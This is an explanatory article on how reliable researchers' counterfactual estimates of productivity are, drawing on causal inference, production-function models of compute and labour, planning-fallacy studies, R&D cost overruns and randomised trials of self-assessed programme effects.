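# How reliable are researchers' estimates of what they would produce with more staff, compute or AI tools?

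## What is a counterfactual estimate of research productivity, and who needs one?

A counterfactual estimate is a person's judgement of what would happen, or would have happened, under conditions that do not hold. A research manager makes one when asked, for example, how much their team would have got done last year with half the compute. (Compute here means the computing power researchers use for experiments, not for the final training of a model or for serving its users.) The same question can be asked about staff, money and AI tools. Funders and managers answer some version of it, usually without writing it down, whenever they decide who gets what. People who forecast automated AI research, which is AI research done by AI systems, have a newer use for the answers. They need to know how much progress depends on people, how much it depends on compute, and how much AI tools already speed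 it up. For much of this they have little evidence besides what researchers tell them.

### Why nobody observes the answer

The manager can look up what the team did last year with the compute it had, but not what it would have done with half the compute, because that year never happened. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Any unit u, such as a pupil, a machine or a research team, has two possible outcomes, Y_t(u) if it gets the treatment and Y_c(u) if it gets the alternative. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), but an observer only ever sees one of the two terms. For example, if a ten-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic course, the school learns the child's test score after that course but never learns the score the same child would have got after the old one.

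Holland describes two ways round the problem. One is to assume that the unit stays the same over time, as people do when they flick a switch on and off and conclude that it controls the light. This works well for switches and laboratory equipment but badly for a research team, which ends the first year knowing more than it did, with its easiest problems solved and some of its staff replaced. The other is to treat some units and not others, and use the difference between the group averages to estimate the average effect. Experimenters can do this with a tool by allowing it on some tasks and forbidding it on others. Doing it with compute would take a company willing to halve the compute budgets of randomly chosen teams for a year, and the result would still be an average, which might not hold for the team whose manager was asked for an estimate.

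### Forecasts come due and counterfactuals do not

Counterfactual estimates are easy to confuse with forecasts, but they are harder to check. "This project will take six months" is a forecast, and it can be checked after six months. Philip Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, explains the difference in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Tournaments let researchers keep score, but someone arguing from a counterfactual is like an experimenter who gets "to invent the data in the control group". His example is the claim that the Soviet Union would have outlived the 1980s if Ronald Reagan had not been president. Liberals and conservatives agree that Reagan nearly died in the 1981 shooting, but they disagree about what would have followed if he had died, and each side feels that it is stating a fact.

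Some questions that look like forecasts are counterfactuals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly survey their staff, and one sample question is how much of a speed-up in AI progress they expect over the next six months as a result of AI tools. After six months, the company will know how much progress it made with the tools but not how much it would have made without them, so it won't be able to check the answers against what happened.

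Counterfactual estimates can be partly checked. Tetlock raises the possibility of asking people, before a decision, what will happen under each option. Only the prediction for the chosen option can be scored, but a person who did well on it may deserve more trust on the other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that this holds only where both predictions draw on the same kind of knowledge. A manager's predictions for a full and a halved compute budget probably do, though the halved budget is further from anything the manager has experienced. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS to improve counterfactual reasoning. Since nobody can re-run history, it had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Those predictions can be scored, but a simulated laboratory would mostly test how well people understand the simulation.

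The missing score matters because people get better by learning how they scored. Kahneman was known for showing how experts fail and Klein for showing how well they do, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) the two psychologists agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions. When they judge that a floor is about to give way, they soon find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set a stricter requirement for experience, which is that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

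A manager estimating the effect of having half the compute may well work in an environment regular enough to learn from, but the feedback is missing. The same thing happens in ordinary hiring. *Why Don't They Learn* points out that managers often hear nothing more about the candidates they turned down, and probably assume they were right to reject them. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. A research manager convinced that compute is the bottleneck could make a milder version of this mistake by assigning the best people to the projects that use the most compute, then taking those projects' success as confirmation.

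Researchers can still be good judges of their own field. Kahneman and Klein hold that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others. A researcher may be able to tell which experiment will work after seeing hundreds succeed or fail within days, but this is little evidence that they can estimate what a year with half the compute would have produced. Asking how sure they are doesn't help much either, because confidence depends largely on whether the available information is coherent, and even very little information can form a coherent story.

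Researchers do get some relevant experience when a cluster goes down for a week, a colleague leaves, or a company cuts off access to an AI tool. These small natural experiments are better than nothing, but they are short. A team that loses compute for a week waits for it to come back, rather than changing what it works on as it would if the loss lasted a year.

### What goes in and what comes out

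Counterfactual estimates often concern staff, money, compute or AI tools. Money has no effect on research until someone spends it on one of the other three, which can take years.

Choosing which output to measure is harder. One can measure the time a given task takes, the amount of work finished (papers, experiments, changes to a codebase), the value of that work, or the pace at which a whole field advances. The same resource can change these by very different amounts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The AI saves a lot of time, because the dashboard would have taken far longer without it, but adds little value, because the project hardly needed a dashboard. People use "uplift", the factor by which output with a resource exceeds output without it, for all of these measures.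 One person's output can also rise by more than the organisation's, because a laboratory in which everyone writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

### From an answer to an exponent

To turn an answer about half the compute into a forecast, one needs a rule that connects inputs to output at levels nobody has tried. Economists call such a rule a production function. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function, which in its simplest form for research is

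output = labour^a × compute^b

The exponents a and b are output elasticities. If b is 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles output, and a 1% increase in compute raises output by about half a per cent. The function uses the same b for a team with ten chips as for one with ten thousand. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) notes that this is restrictive and that the inputs are hard to measure. But like most long-run economic forecasting, it uses the function because it is convenient and has fitted the data well enough.

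Suppose the manager answers that the team would have produced 75% as much with half the compute and the same staff. Then 0.5^b = 0.75, so b = ln 0.75 / ln 0.5 = 0.42. If a colleague says 65%, b = 0.62. With ten times the compute, the manager's exponent implies 2.6 times the output (10^0.42), and the colleague's implies 4.2 times. With a hundred times the compute, the figures are 6.8 and 17.5. The two roughly agree about last year but differ widely about the future, because the question covers a single halving, while a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, and the gap between their answers compounds with each doubling.

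The shape of the function matters as well, and the manager's answer gives no information about it. Cobb-Douglas assumes a middling degree of substitution between inputs. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, describes how easily one input can stand in for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the more general form, which has the same σ everywhere:

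output = (γ × compute^r + (1 − γ) × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Whitfill and Wu see arguments for both substitutes and complements in AI research. More researchers can design and choose experiments better, and so need fewer of them. But ideas eventually need testing, and large tests need large amounts of compute.

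If one fits this formula to the same two answers, with present inputs and output set to 1, ten times the compute multiplies the output of an unchanged staff as follows:

| Output with half the compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 65% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

In the σ = 0.5 column, even unlimited compute would not raise the 75% team's output above 1.5 times its present level. An interviewer could try to find the right column by also asking what the team would produce with half its staff. For the 75% team, the answers would be 60%, 67% and 71% of present output in the three columns, and it is hard to believe that anyone's intuition is precise enough to tell these apart.

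Forecasts of automated AI research depend heavily on σ. Suppose AI systems can replace human researchers, so that labour grows rapidly while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, total research effort then has a ceiling. Progress could still run away, but only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they think is fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is at least possible.

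Forecasters therefore have to estimate these quantities, and many of their estimates are guesses. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a detailed model of when AI will automate AI research, warns that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Thomas Kwa's much smaller model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), uses a Cobb-Douglas function whose parameters Kwa describes as "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from "asking around". His parameter ranges imply that a laboratory with half the compute would keep between 54% and 70% of its research output. In that model, the split between labour and compute has only a modest effect on the predicted date of automation, since both inputs are growing quickly. Another input is how much AI already contributes, and Kwa's suggestions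 for estimating it more precisely include asking staff at AI companies.

### Bias, noise and calibration

Answers of this kind can be biased or noisy. Bias is error that runs in the same direction on average, and noise is scatter between people or occasions. Suppose the true figure for half the compute is 70%. If ten managers all say 60%, their answers are biased, whereas if their answers range from 50% to 90% and average 70%, they are noisy. Averaging the answers of more people reduces noise but not bias. One person's answers can also be noisy. Kahneman and Klein note that experts who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

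A survey can measure the noise in counterfactual estimates by asking the same person again or comparing colleagues in the same team, but measuring bias requires a true value to compare them with. There are reasons to expect bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that much of the evidence on AI's part in AI research consists of self-reports from researchers at the leading laboratories, who have incentives to emphasise it. If they all err in the same direction, a larger sample will make the result look more precise without correcting the error.

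People are well calibrated if, for example, their 90% ranges contain the true value nine times in ten. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players as groups that show little overconfidence, and all of them regularly learn how their judgements turned out. Someone estimating a counterfactual can't check the answer. At best, they can practise on related questions that can be checked, such as how long next month's experiments will take, and hope that their calibration carries over.

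Forecasters still ask practitioners because practitioners know things that no dataset records, such as which experiments waited in the queue, which ideas they dropped because testing would have taken too many resources, and which analyses they ran only because an AI tool made them easy. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, company records such as productivity metrics and logs of code changes would be more informative than opinions, but companies keep them private. METR defends surveys as cheap and easy to run inside a company, but concedes that respondents find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Someone can remember correctly which experiments were delayed and still misjudge how much more they would have produced with more resources, because that estimate depends on an informal mental model of how output depends on staff,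 compute and tools.

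## How well do people predict the time, cost and success of their own projects?

Someone who says a project would go twice as fast with more help is comparing two predictions: how long it would take as things stand, and how long it would take with the help. Nobody can check that comparison, but researchers have checked many individual predictions about student essays, computer programs, weapons, drugs and clinical trials, and found that people were usually too optimistic.

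### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take despite knowing that similar work overran. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed it in scientists and writers, who keep setting unrealistic schedules after years of missing them. The paper attributes the error to people relying mostly on singular information, which concerns the case at hand, rather than distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, singular information includes its author and plot, while distributional information includes the sales of novels in general. People planning a project usually imagine each step and add up the times. Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach, and many later writers call it the inside view. The external approach, or outside view, is to ask how long such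 projects usually take.

The inside view leads to optimism because a plan describes how things go right. A building will open on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. Each problem is unlikely, but there are many. If there are ten independent problems, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9^10, or 35%. Planners who add a margin for slippage usually add too little because they stay close to the original estimate.

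In the first study in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded when they did. The 33 students who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average and took 56, or 1.6 times as long. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the average overrun for all 37 was larger. The interviewer also asked when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

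Although the students were too optimistic as a group, their predictions were still informative. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who predicted later dates than their classmates generally did finish later.

In another of these studies, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for the project made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3%, and past experience 7%, mostly of projects that had gone well. Buehler and colleagues then tried to get people to use their past experience when predicting. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The computer logged when each student finished. Before predicting, some students recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar assignments. Others recalled this, then worked out when they would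 finish the tutorial if they kept to their habit and described a plausible way this could happen.

| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

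Recalling the past had almost no effect by itself. When students also connected it to the task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because about as many students predicted too late a date as too early a one.

People tend to be too pessimistic about how long other people's projects will take. Buehler and colleagues gave another 123 students information about students from the first row of the table and asked when those students would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, but the true figure was 6.8. They thought more about past lateness and possible problems than the students doing the work had. A research manager estimating for a team is partly an observer, so managers and staff may well err in opposite directions.

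### Motivation, memory and regression

Besides taking the inside view, people may predict early dates because they hope to meet them or want to impress whoever is asking. To test whether students were trying to impress, Buehler and colleagues told some of them that the study was about the accuracy of predictions and that they would have to report their actual finishing times. These students were just as optimistic as the rest. Students also seemed to believe their predictions. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by the predicted time, but did so for 37% of them. Hope is harder to rule out because students lost little by missing their predicted date if they still met the deadline, though Kahneman and Tversky note that the planning fallacy often appears even where underestimates are penalized.

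People may also predict too little time because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were, which would bias their predictions even when they take the outside view. But the students in the tutorial study recalled usually finishing about a day before a deadline and then finished the tutorial several days early, so relying on memory would have made them too pessimistic. In a separate set of experiments, people underestimated how long future tasks would take but not how long past ones had taken. The way people explain past delays also seems to keep them from learning. Students who finished late rated their reasons as more temporary and more specific to that assignment than students who finished on time did, and people who blame a delay on something temporary have no reason to plan differently next time.

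People also make errors by ignoring regression towards the mean, the tendency of extreme cases to be followed by more ordinary ones. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people match their predictions to their impressions. For example, an editor who thinks a manuscript is better than 95% of its rivals predicts sales in the top 5%, although sales depend on much besides the manuscript. The best prediction lies between the impression and the average, and it should be closer to the average the less closely the impression is related to the outcome. Similarly, a planner whose project looks unusually quick should expect it to be only somewhat quicker than average.

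Regression to the mean also complicates the evidence on short tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed psychological research, much of it on tasks lasting minutes, and engineering research on projects lasting months. Across the two, people tend to overestimate the time small tasks take and underestimate the time large ones take. Some of this pattern would appear even if the estimates were unbiased. Suppose a programmer estimates ten hours for each of two tasks, and one takes five hours while the other takes fifteen. The estimates are right on average, but sorting the tasks by how long they took will show an overestimate for the short task and an underestimate for the long one. Sorting by the estimate tends to produce the reverse, because the lowest estimates include many that were too low.

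The student studies also don't separate errors about how much work a task takes from errors about when students will do it. The tutorial took about an hour, so a student who finished it a day late had misjudged when they would get round to it, not the amount of work. Brunnermeier et al. (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, treat this as half of the phenomenon, since people leave most of the work to the end. Estimates of research productivity are mainly about how much work something takes, so the records of software projects are a better guide.

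### Software projects

Software companies estimate effort in working hours for bids and budgets. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* summarises surveys of how accurate these estimates were, the earliest of which covered 72 projects in 23 large organisations in the early 1980s. The review found that 60–80% of projects overran in effort or schedule, and that the average overrun was 30–40%. The best-known survey, done by the consultancy Standish Group in 1994, reported a much higher average overrun of 89%, but the review lists no response rate for it.

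Most companies rely on the judgement of experienced staff rather than on formulas to estimate software projects. Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, found no substantial evidence that formal models do better. He recommends that estimators use written records of earlier tasks, criticise their own estimates and learn how accurate those estimates were, and that companies combine estimates from several people. He also warns against confusing a realistic estimate with a bid meant to win a contract.

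Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that project managers and developers were more optimistic, and less realistic, than sales managers and user analysts, so technical staff surveyed about their own productivity may be somewhat optimistic too. In a controlled experiment, he found that experts' estimates became less optimistic when they discussed them in a group. Breaking a task into parts and estimating each one also tends to raise the total, but doesn't always make it more accurate. In an experiment that included an office task, two groups' estimates of the whole were 13% and 26% too low, while estimates built up from the parts were 0% and 8% too low. But in a study of software tasks, estimates built up from the parts were higher and less accurate.

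### Weapons, drugs and industrial research

Research and development projects overrun by more than software projects do. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962), by the RAND economists Andrew Marshall and William Meckling, compared the earliest estimates of unit production cost for 22 aircraft and missiles with the latest figures. Two analysts each adjusted the data for inflation and the number of units built. The latest figure averaged 3.2 times the earliest by one analyst's calculation and 2.4 times by the other's. The data were messy, and some of the latest figures were still estimates.

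Overruns depended heavily on how new the technology was. Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to grade each project by the size of the advance it attempted. The average ratio was about 1.3 for small advances, 1.8 for medium ones and between 3.4 and 5.0 for large ones. Cargo aircraft built from proven engines and airframes came in close to their estimates, while missiles, which needed new guidance and propulsion, did not. Performance ended up close to what the planners had promised. Contractors faced serious penalties for missing a performance target and few for missing a budget, so troubled projects ran over on cost and time instead.

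Designs nearly always changed during a project, so estimators could claim they had costed a different product. Marshall and Meckling thought these changes caused most of the estimating error in major projects, and that estimators were fairly good at costing a fixed design. A researcher estimating what a project would have taken with half the compute has the same problem, because the design would have changed too.

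*Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (Mansfield 1996) summarises what the economist Edwin Mansfield and his students found in records from two drug companies. At the prescription drug company, more than 80% of projects exceeded their estimates. For new chemical entities, that company spent 2.25 times as much as planned and took 1.9 times as long. Both companies overran by more on new products than on variations of existing ones.

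*Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) covers 144 projects from five industrial laboratories. Initial forecasts of total cost were most accurate at one laboratory, where they explained only 25% of the variance in actual costs, even after a linear correction fitted to the same data. At a laboratory that forecast costs just one year ahead, the forecasts explained 57–74%. At another, projects that customers suggested cost 1.3 times their estimates and those that laboratory staff suggested cost 2.2 times theirs. The overruns probably differed because customers asked for modest changes to existing products.

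| Projects | Source | Cost or effort, actual ÷ estimate | Time, actual ÷ estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student theses | Buehler and colleagues | – | 1.6 | 30% finished by the predicted date |
| Software | *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* | 1.3–1.4 | – | 60–80% overran in effort or schedule |
| 22 weapon systems (10 for time) | Marshall and Meckling | 2.4–3.2 | 1.5 | Cost from 0.6 to 14.7, time from 1.1 to 2.5 |
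| Prescription drug company | Mansfield | 1.8 | 1.6 | More than 80% overran |
| Non-prescription drug company | Mansfield | 2.1 | 3.0 | – |
| One chemical laboratory | Meadows and Marquis | 1.3–2.2, by source of the idea | – | 38% met the estimate, 25% cost more than 2.4 times as much |

Most of the research records in the table are more than fifty years old. In the 1990s, Mansfield asked a small sample of research executives whether forecasts had improved, and they thought not. Many believed that forecasts had become worse because companies had cut the staff who made them.

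Incentives explain part of the bias. Contractors wanted the work, and the military wanted Congress to pay for it. Some of the bias would arise even if estimators were honest, because companies fund the projects that look best. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive gives an example with three drug projects, each worth $100 million, whose estimated values are right on average but have a standard deviation of $75 million. A company that always picks the project with the highest estimate will, on average, expect $163 million and get $100 million. Similarly, choosing projects for their low cost estimates leads to budget overruns. Survey answers about one's own output are not selected this way, so the overruns in the table may exaggerate how optimistic respondents would be.

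### Predicting success

Estimates of a project's chance of success can be right on average but of little use for predicting which projects will succeed. At the non-prescription drug company, staff estimated the chance of technical success for 79 projects at the proposal stage. The average estimate was 81%, and 76% of the projects succeeded. But even with the best possible use of these estimates, Mansfield would have misclassified 30% of the projects, compared with 36% by chance. Staff were too pessimistic about small technical advances and too optimistic about larger ones, and the two errors roughly balanced. Meadows and Marquis found forecasts of success similarly unhelpful in the laboratories they studied, which typically spent more than half of their development budgets on projects that never became commercial successes.

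*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, 740 of whom gave probabilities for three outcomes. On average, they gave their trials a 60% chance of a statistically significant main result (the actual rate was 43%), a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients (43%) and a 72% chance of closing on time (13%).

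Benjamin and colleagues scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.25 on results, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on timing. A rule that gave every trial a 27% chance of closing on time, the historical rate, scored 0.14. The investigators did have some ability to tell which trials would succeed. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed trial, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time. The equivalent figure for closing on time was 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The low response rate limits how far these figures apply to other investigators.

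Feedback did not always help either. One large company forecast the profits from each new product and process and revised the forecasts every year. A year after development ended, 62% of the forecasts for products and half of those for processes were wrong by a factor of two or more. Four years later, the shares had fallen to 15% for products and 6% for processes. But when Mansfield compared innovations from different years, he found no sign that the company's first forecasts were improving. The company got accurate feedback only after years, and by then it was making forecasts for different products.

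### Correcting a forecast with a reference class

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure that combines the outside view with the planner's own knowledge. The planner picks a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases, and finds out how they turned out. They then make an intuitive estimate, judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, and move the estimate towards the class average accordingly. If r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes, the correction is

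corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

If similar projects took 20 months on average, the planner estimates 12 months, and the correlation (r) between the planner's estimates and outcomes is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 16 months. If the correlation were zero, the corrected estimate would be 20 months.

A simpler version multiplies the estimate by the usual overrun. The thesis students took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, so a student who says 30 days should plan for about 49. Both versions need records of similar cases, and the planner has to decide what counts as similar. For a new novel, the class could be the author's earlier books, books on the same topic or all novels. A narrower class has more similar cases but fewer of them. The choice is harder for new technology, because there may be no similar earlier project. Kahneman and Tversky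 suggest comparing percentage overruns instead of costs, since planners in very different fields make similar mistakes. *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction* (Harman, 1970), a RAND study, took a related approach to weapons and allowed for the degree of technological advance and how early the estimate was made.

Multiplying every estimate by a standard factor reduces bias more than noise, and Marshall and Meckling warned that substantial errors would remain. One missile in their sample cost 14.7 times its first estimate and another cost 1.1 times, so no single multiplier could have been right for both. Planners can show the remaining uncertainty by giving a range. Jørgensen and Sjøberg developed a way to derive such a range from an estimator's past accuracy and tried it on 145 software tasks. For example, if 80% of past tasks took between 0.9 and 1.6 times their estimates,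 a new estimate of 100 hours becomes a range of 90 to 160 hours with 80% confidence.

Some predictions have no reference class of similar past cases. Kahneman and Tversky's example was the date of a cure for leukaemia. A laboratory that has never spent a year on half its compute has the same problem in estimating what it would produce. It can still find out how far its ordinary projects overrun their estimates, but those errors may or may not carry over into a comparison of two estimates.

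### When the errors cancel

Suppose a researcher predicts that a project will take 10 weeks with present resources and 5 weeks with extra help, which implies an uplift of 2x. If both versions overrun by 30%, they take 13 weeks and 6.5 weeks, and the uplift is still 2x. If the version with help overruns by 60%, it takes 8 weeks, and the uplift is 13/8, or 1.6x. In general,

true uplift = predicted uplift × (1 + overrun without help) / (1 + overrun with help)

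If a researcher's predictions with and without the extra resources are wrong by the same percentage, the errors cancel, however large they are. A researcher whose projects always take 50% longer than predicted could still be right about the uplift. The overruns in the table therefore do not show how wrong a counterfactual estimate will be, because they do not show whether the two predictions are off by the same percentage.

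Projects will probably often overrun by different percentages with and without help. Many delays, such as illness, a broken machine or a slow approval, don't depend on the amount of work. Suppose a project is estimated to take 10 weeks without help and 5 weeks with it. If these delays add three weeks either way, it takes 13 weeks or 8, and the uplift is 1.6x instead of 2x. Mansfield's drug companies fit this pattern, since projects with shorter estimated durations had larger percentage overruns. Some of that would appear anyway, because underestimated projects are more likely to be counted as short. The tendency to underestimate large tasks more than small ones would, on its own, make the true uplift larger than 2x.

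Unfamiliarity is probably the main reason that estimates with and without a resource are biased by different amounts. Someone used to working without a tool who imagines having it is comparing a familiar project with an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar project overruns by more, as the technically ambitious weapons did, the estimated uplift will be too high. Extra staff pose a similar problem, because planners tend to forget that newcomers need training. Once people have used a tool for several years, working without it becomes the unfamiliar case, and the bias may reverse.

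When only one of the two figures is a prediction, its error does not cancel out. Suppose a project took 6.5 weeks with help and would have taken 13 without it. If the researcher plans the unaided version in their head and estimates 10 weeks, the estimated uplift is 10/6.5, or about 1.5x, instead of 2x. In this case the planning fallacy makes the help look less useful than it was.

Dividing the estimated time without extra resources by the estimated time with them also leaves random error in the uplift. Suppose a researcher's estimates of duration are typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the uplift will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the same person misjudges the same difficulties in both cases, the factor falls to about 1.3. Estimates of a true 2x uplift would still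 typically range from 1.5x to 2.6x.

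## How close are people's own estimates when a trial reveals what would have happened?

Researchers can check counterfactual estimates in a randomised trial, where a lottery decides who gets a resource. Only chance separates winners from losers, so the losers' average is a good estimate of what the winners would have averaged without the resource. Researchers can ask winners what they would have done without it and compare their average answer with the losers' actual average. They can also ask losers what they would have done with it and compare their average answer with the winners' actual average.

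For winners, the two quantities to compare are

estimated effect = winners' actual outcome − winners' stated outcome without the resource

true average effect = winners' actual outcome − losers' actual outcome

Suppose 60% of trainees have jobs a year after a course. They put their chance of having a job without it at 50% on average, but only 45% of the people who lost the lottery have one. The trainees' answers imply that the course raised employment by 10 percentage points, when the actual increase was 15. People who overrate how well they would have done without a resource therefore underrate its effect, and vice versa. Because the method compares averages, it detects bias but misses individual errors that cancel out.

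### Survival and growth

McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, made both comparisons with entrants to YouWiN!, a business plan competition that Nigeria's president launched in 2011. The organisers drew 729 winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists and gave each about $50,000. McKenzie (2015), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, followed the entrants for three years and found that winners were more likely to start a firm and keep it going, and had higher sales and profits. Winning also raised the chance of having a firm with ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points, a large increase in a country where, according to the World Bank, 99.6% of firms have fewer than ten.

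McKenzie then asked winners and losers to imagine that their result had gone the other way. They gave the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, the number of employees they would have and their monthly sales.

Losers were reasonably accurate about how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm. McKenzie cautions that this may not show good judgement. Winners were almost certain to be running a firm, so losers who thought the same would have been true of them could not be far wrong. Employees and sales have no such upper limit, and losers greatly overestimated how much winning would have increased them.

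Winners overestimated the effect of the money on both survival and size, which means they underestimated how well they would have done without it. For example, if winners average ten employees and losers five, but winners think they would have had three without the money, they would estimate an uplift of 3.3x when the true figure is 2x.

The entrants' answers also failed to show which groups gained most from winning. If everyone had exaggerated by the same factor, the answers would still have ranked the groups correctly, but the errors of McKenzie's entrants were not that uniform. The thesis students' predictions of their own finishing dates were better in this respect, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later. If research teams' estimates of what they would gain from more compute were like the entrants' answers, a manager could not use them to decide which teams should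 get it.

### Credit for a programme that did little

People can also think a resource had an effect when it had almost none. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) studied the Job Training Partnership Act programme, the main US training programme for disadvantaged workers from 1982 to 1998. In the late 1980s, evaluators randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites to either the programme or a control group. About 18 months later, they asked participants whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better at work.

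Smith and colleagues (2012), in a presentation of the same research, set the answers beside the measured effects:

| Group | Said it helped | Effect on 18-month earnings (standard error) | Effect on chance of any job in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 (379) | +3 points |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 (236) | +3 points |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 (463) | +1 point |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 (295) | +4 points |

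The two groups of young people were the most positive about the programme and gained the least in earnings. The loss for young men could be due to chance, but a large gain is unlikely, since a 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $1,680 to a gain of $130. Smaller groups defined by age, race, schooling, marital status or site showed no relationship between people's answers and the programme's effects either.

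Smith and colleagues also estimated the effect for individuals. They assumed that someone at the 75th percentile of earnings in the programme, for example, would have been at the 75th percentile without it, and compared that person with the control group's 75th percentile. People's answers about whether the programme had helped were positively correlated with these estimates for adult women (0.77), uncorrelated for adult men, and negatively correlated for young people. Even among people who earned nothing in the 18 months, more than half said that the programme had helped.

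Rough substitutes for the effect did predict the answers. People were more likely to say that the programme had helped if they had a job or high earnings, if their earnings had risen since they joined, or if they had received one of the more expensive services, such as classroom training in an occupation. Smith and colleagues call such respondents "lay scientists". Some look at the evidence but compare the wrong things, and others reason from a theory, such as that expensive training must work better.

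Comparing before with after is especially misleading here because people tend to join training programmes when their earnings have dipped. Suppose someone who usually earns $1,000 a month loses hours, earns only $600, enrols, and a year later earns $1,000 a month again. Their monthly earnings rose by $400, but if the control group's earnings recovered just as much, the programme had no effect on earnings. Research managers run the same risk if they give extra staff or compute to stalled projects, since some would have recovered anyway.

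People can get the comparison wrong even when nothing has changed, because they misremember how things were before. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a three-week study skills class or a waiting list. The class had no significant effect on grades, and afterwards both groups rated their skills about the same. But the students who took the class reported more improvement, because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

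The mismatch in the training study may not be entirely the participants' fault. The question didn't specify a period or say how much help counted, and people may have been thinking of better jobs, later earnings or a friendly office. The measured effects were also imprecise and varied little between groups, which makes any relationship hard to detect. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), Smith, Whalley and Wilcox report two more trials. One offered supported jobs to people such as school dropouts and former prisoners, and again participants' answers had essentially no relationship to the measured effects. The other tested a Connecticut welfare reform that included a time limit on benefits, and it showed a modest relationship, mostly among older participants. Its survey had asked people whether the time limit made them go to work sooner, and Smith and colleagues suspect that this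 more specific wording explains the stronger relationship.

### Judging oneself and judging others

Participants in a Nairobi trial gave good answers to one version of a question and bad answers to another. *A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2017) reports the trial, which involved young women in three poor neighbourhoods. One group could join a franchise programme that combined training, start-up capital and mentoring. Another received an unconditional cash grant worth $239, and a control group received neither. Between 14 and 22 months later, 24% of the control group were self-employed, and the franchise programme and the grant had each raised self-employment by about 12 percentage points.

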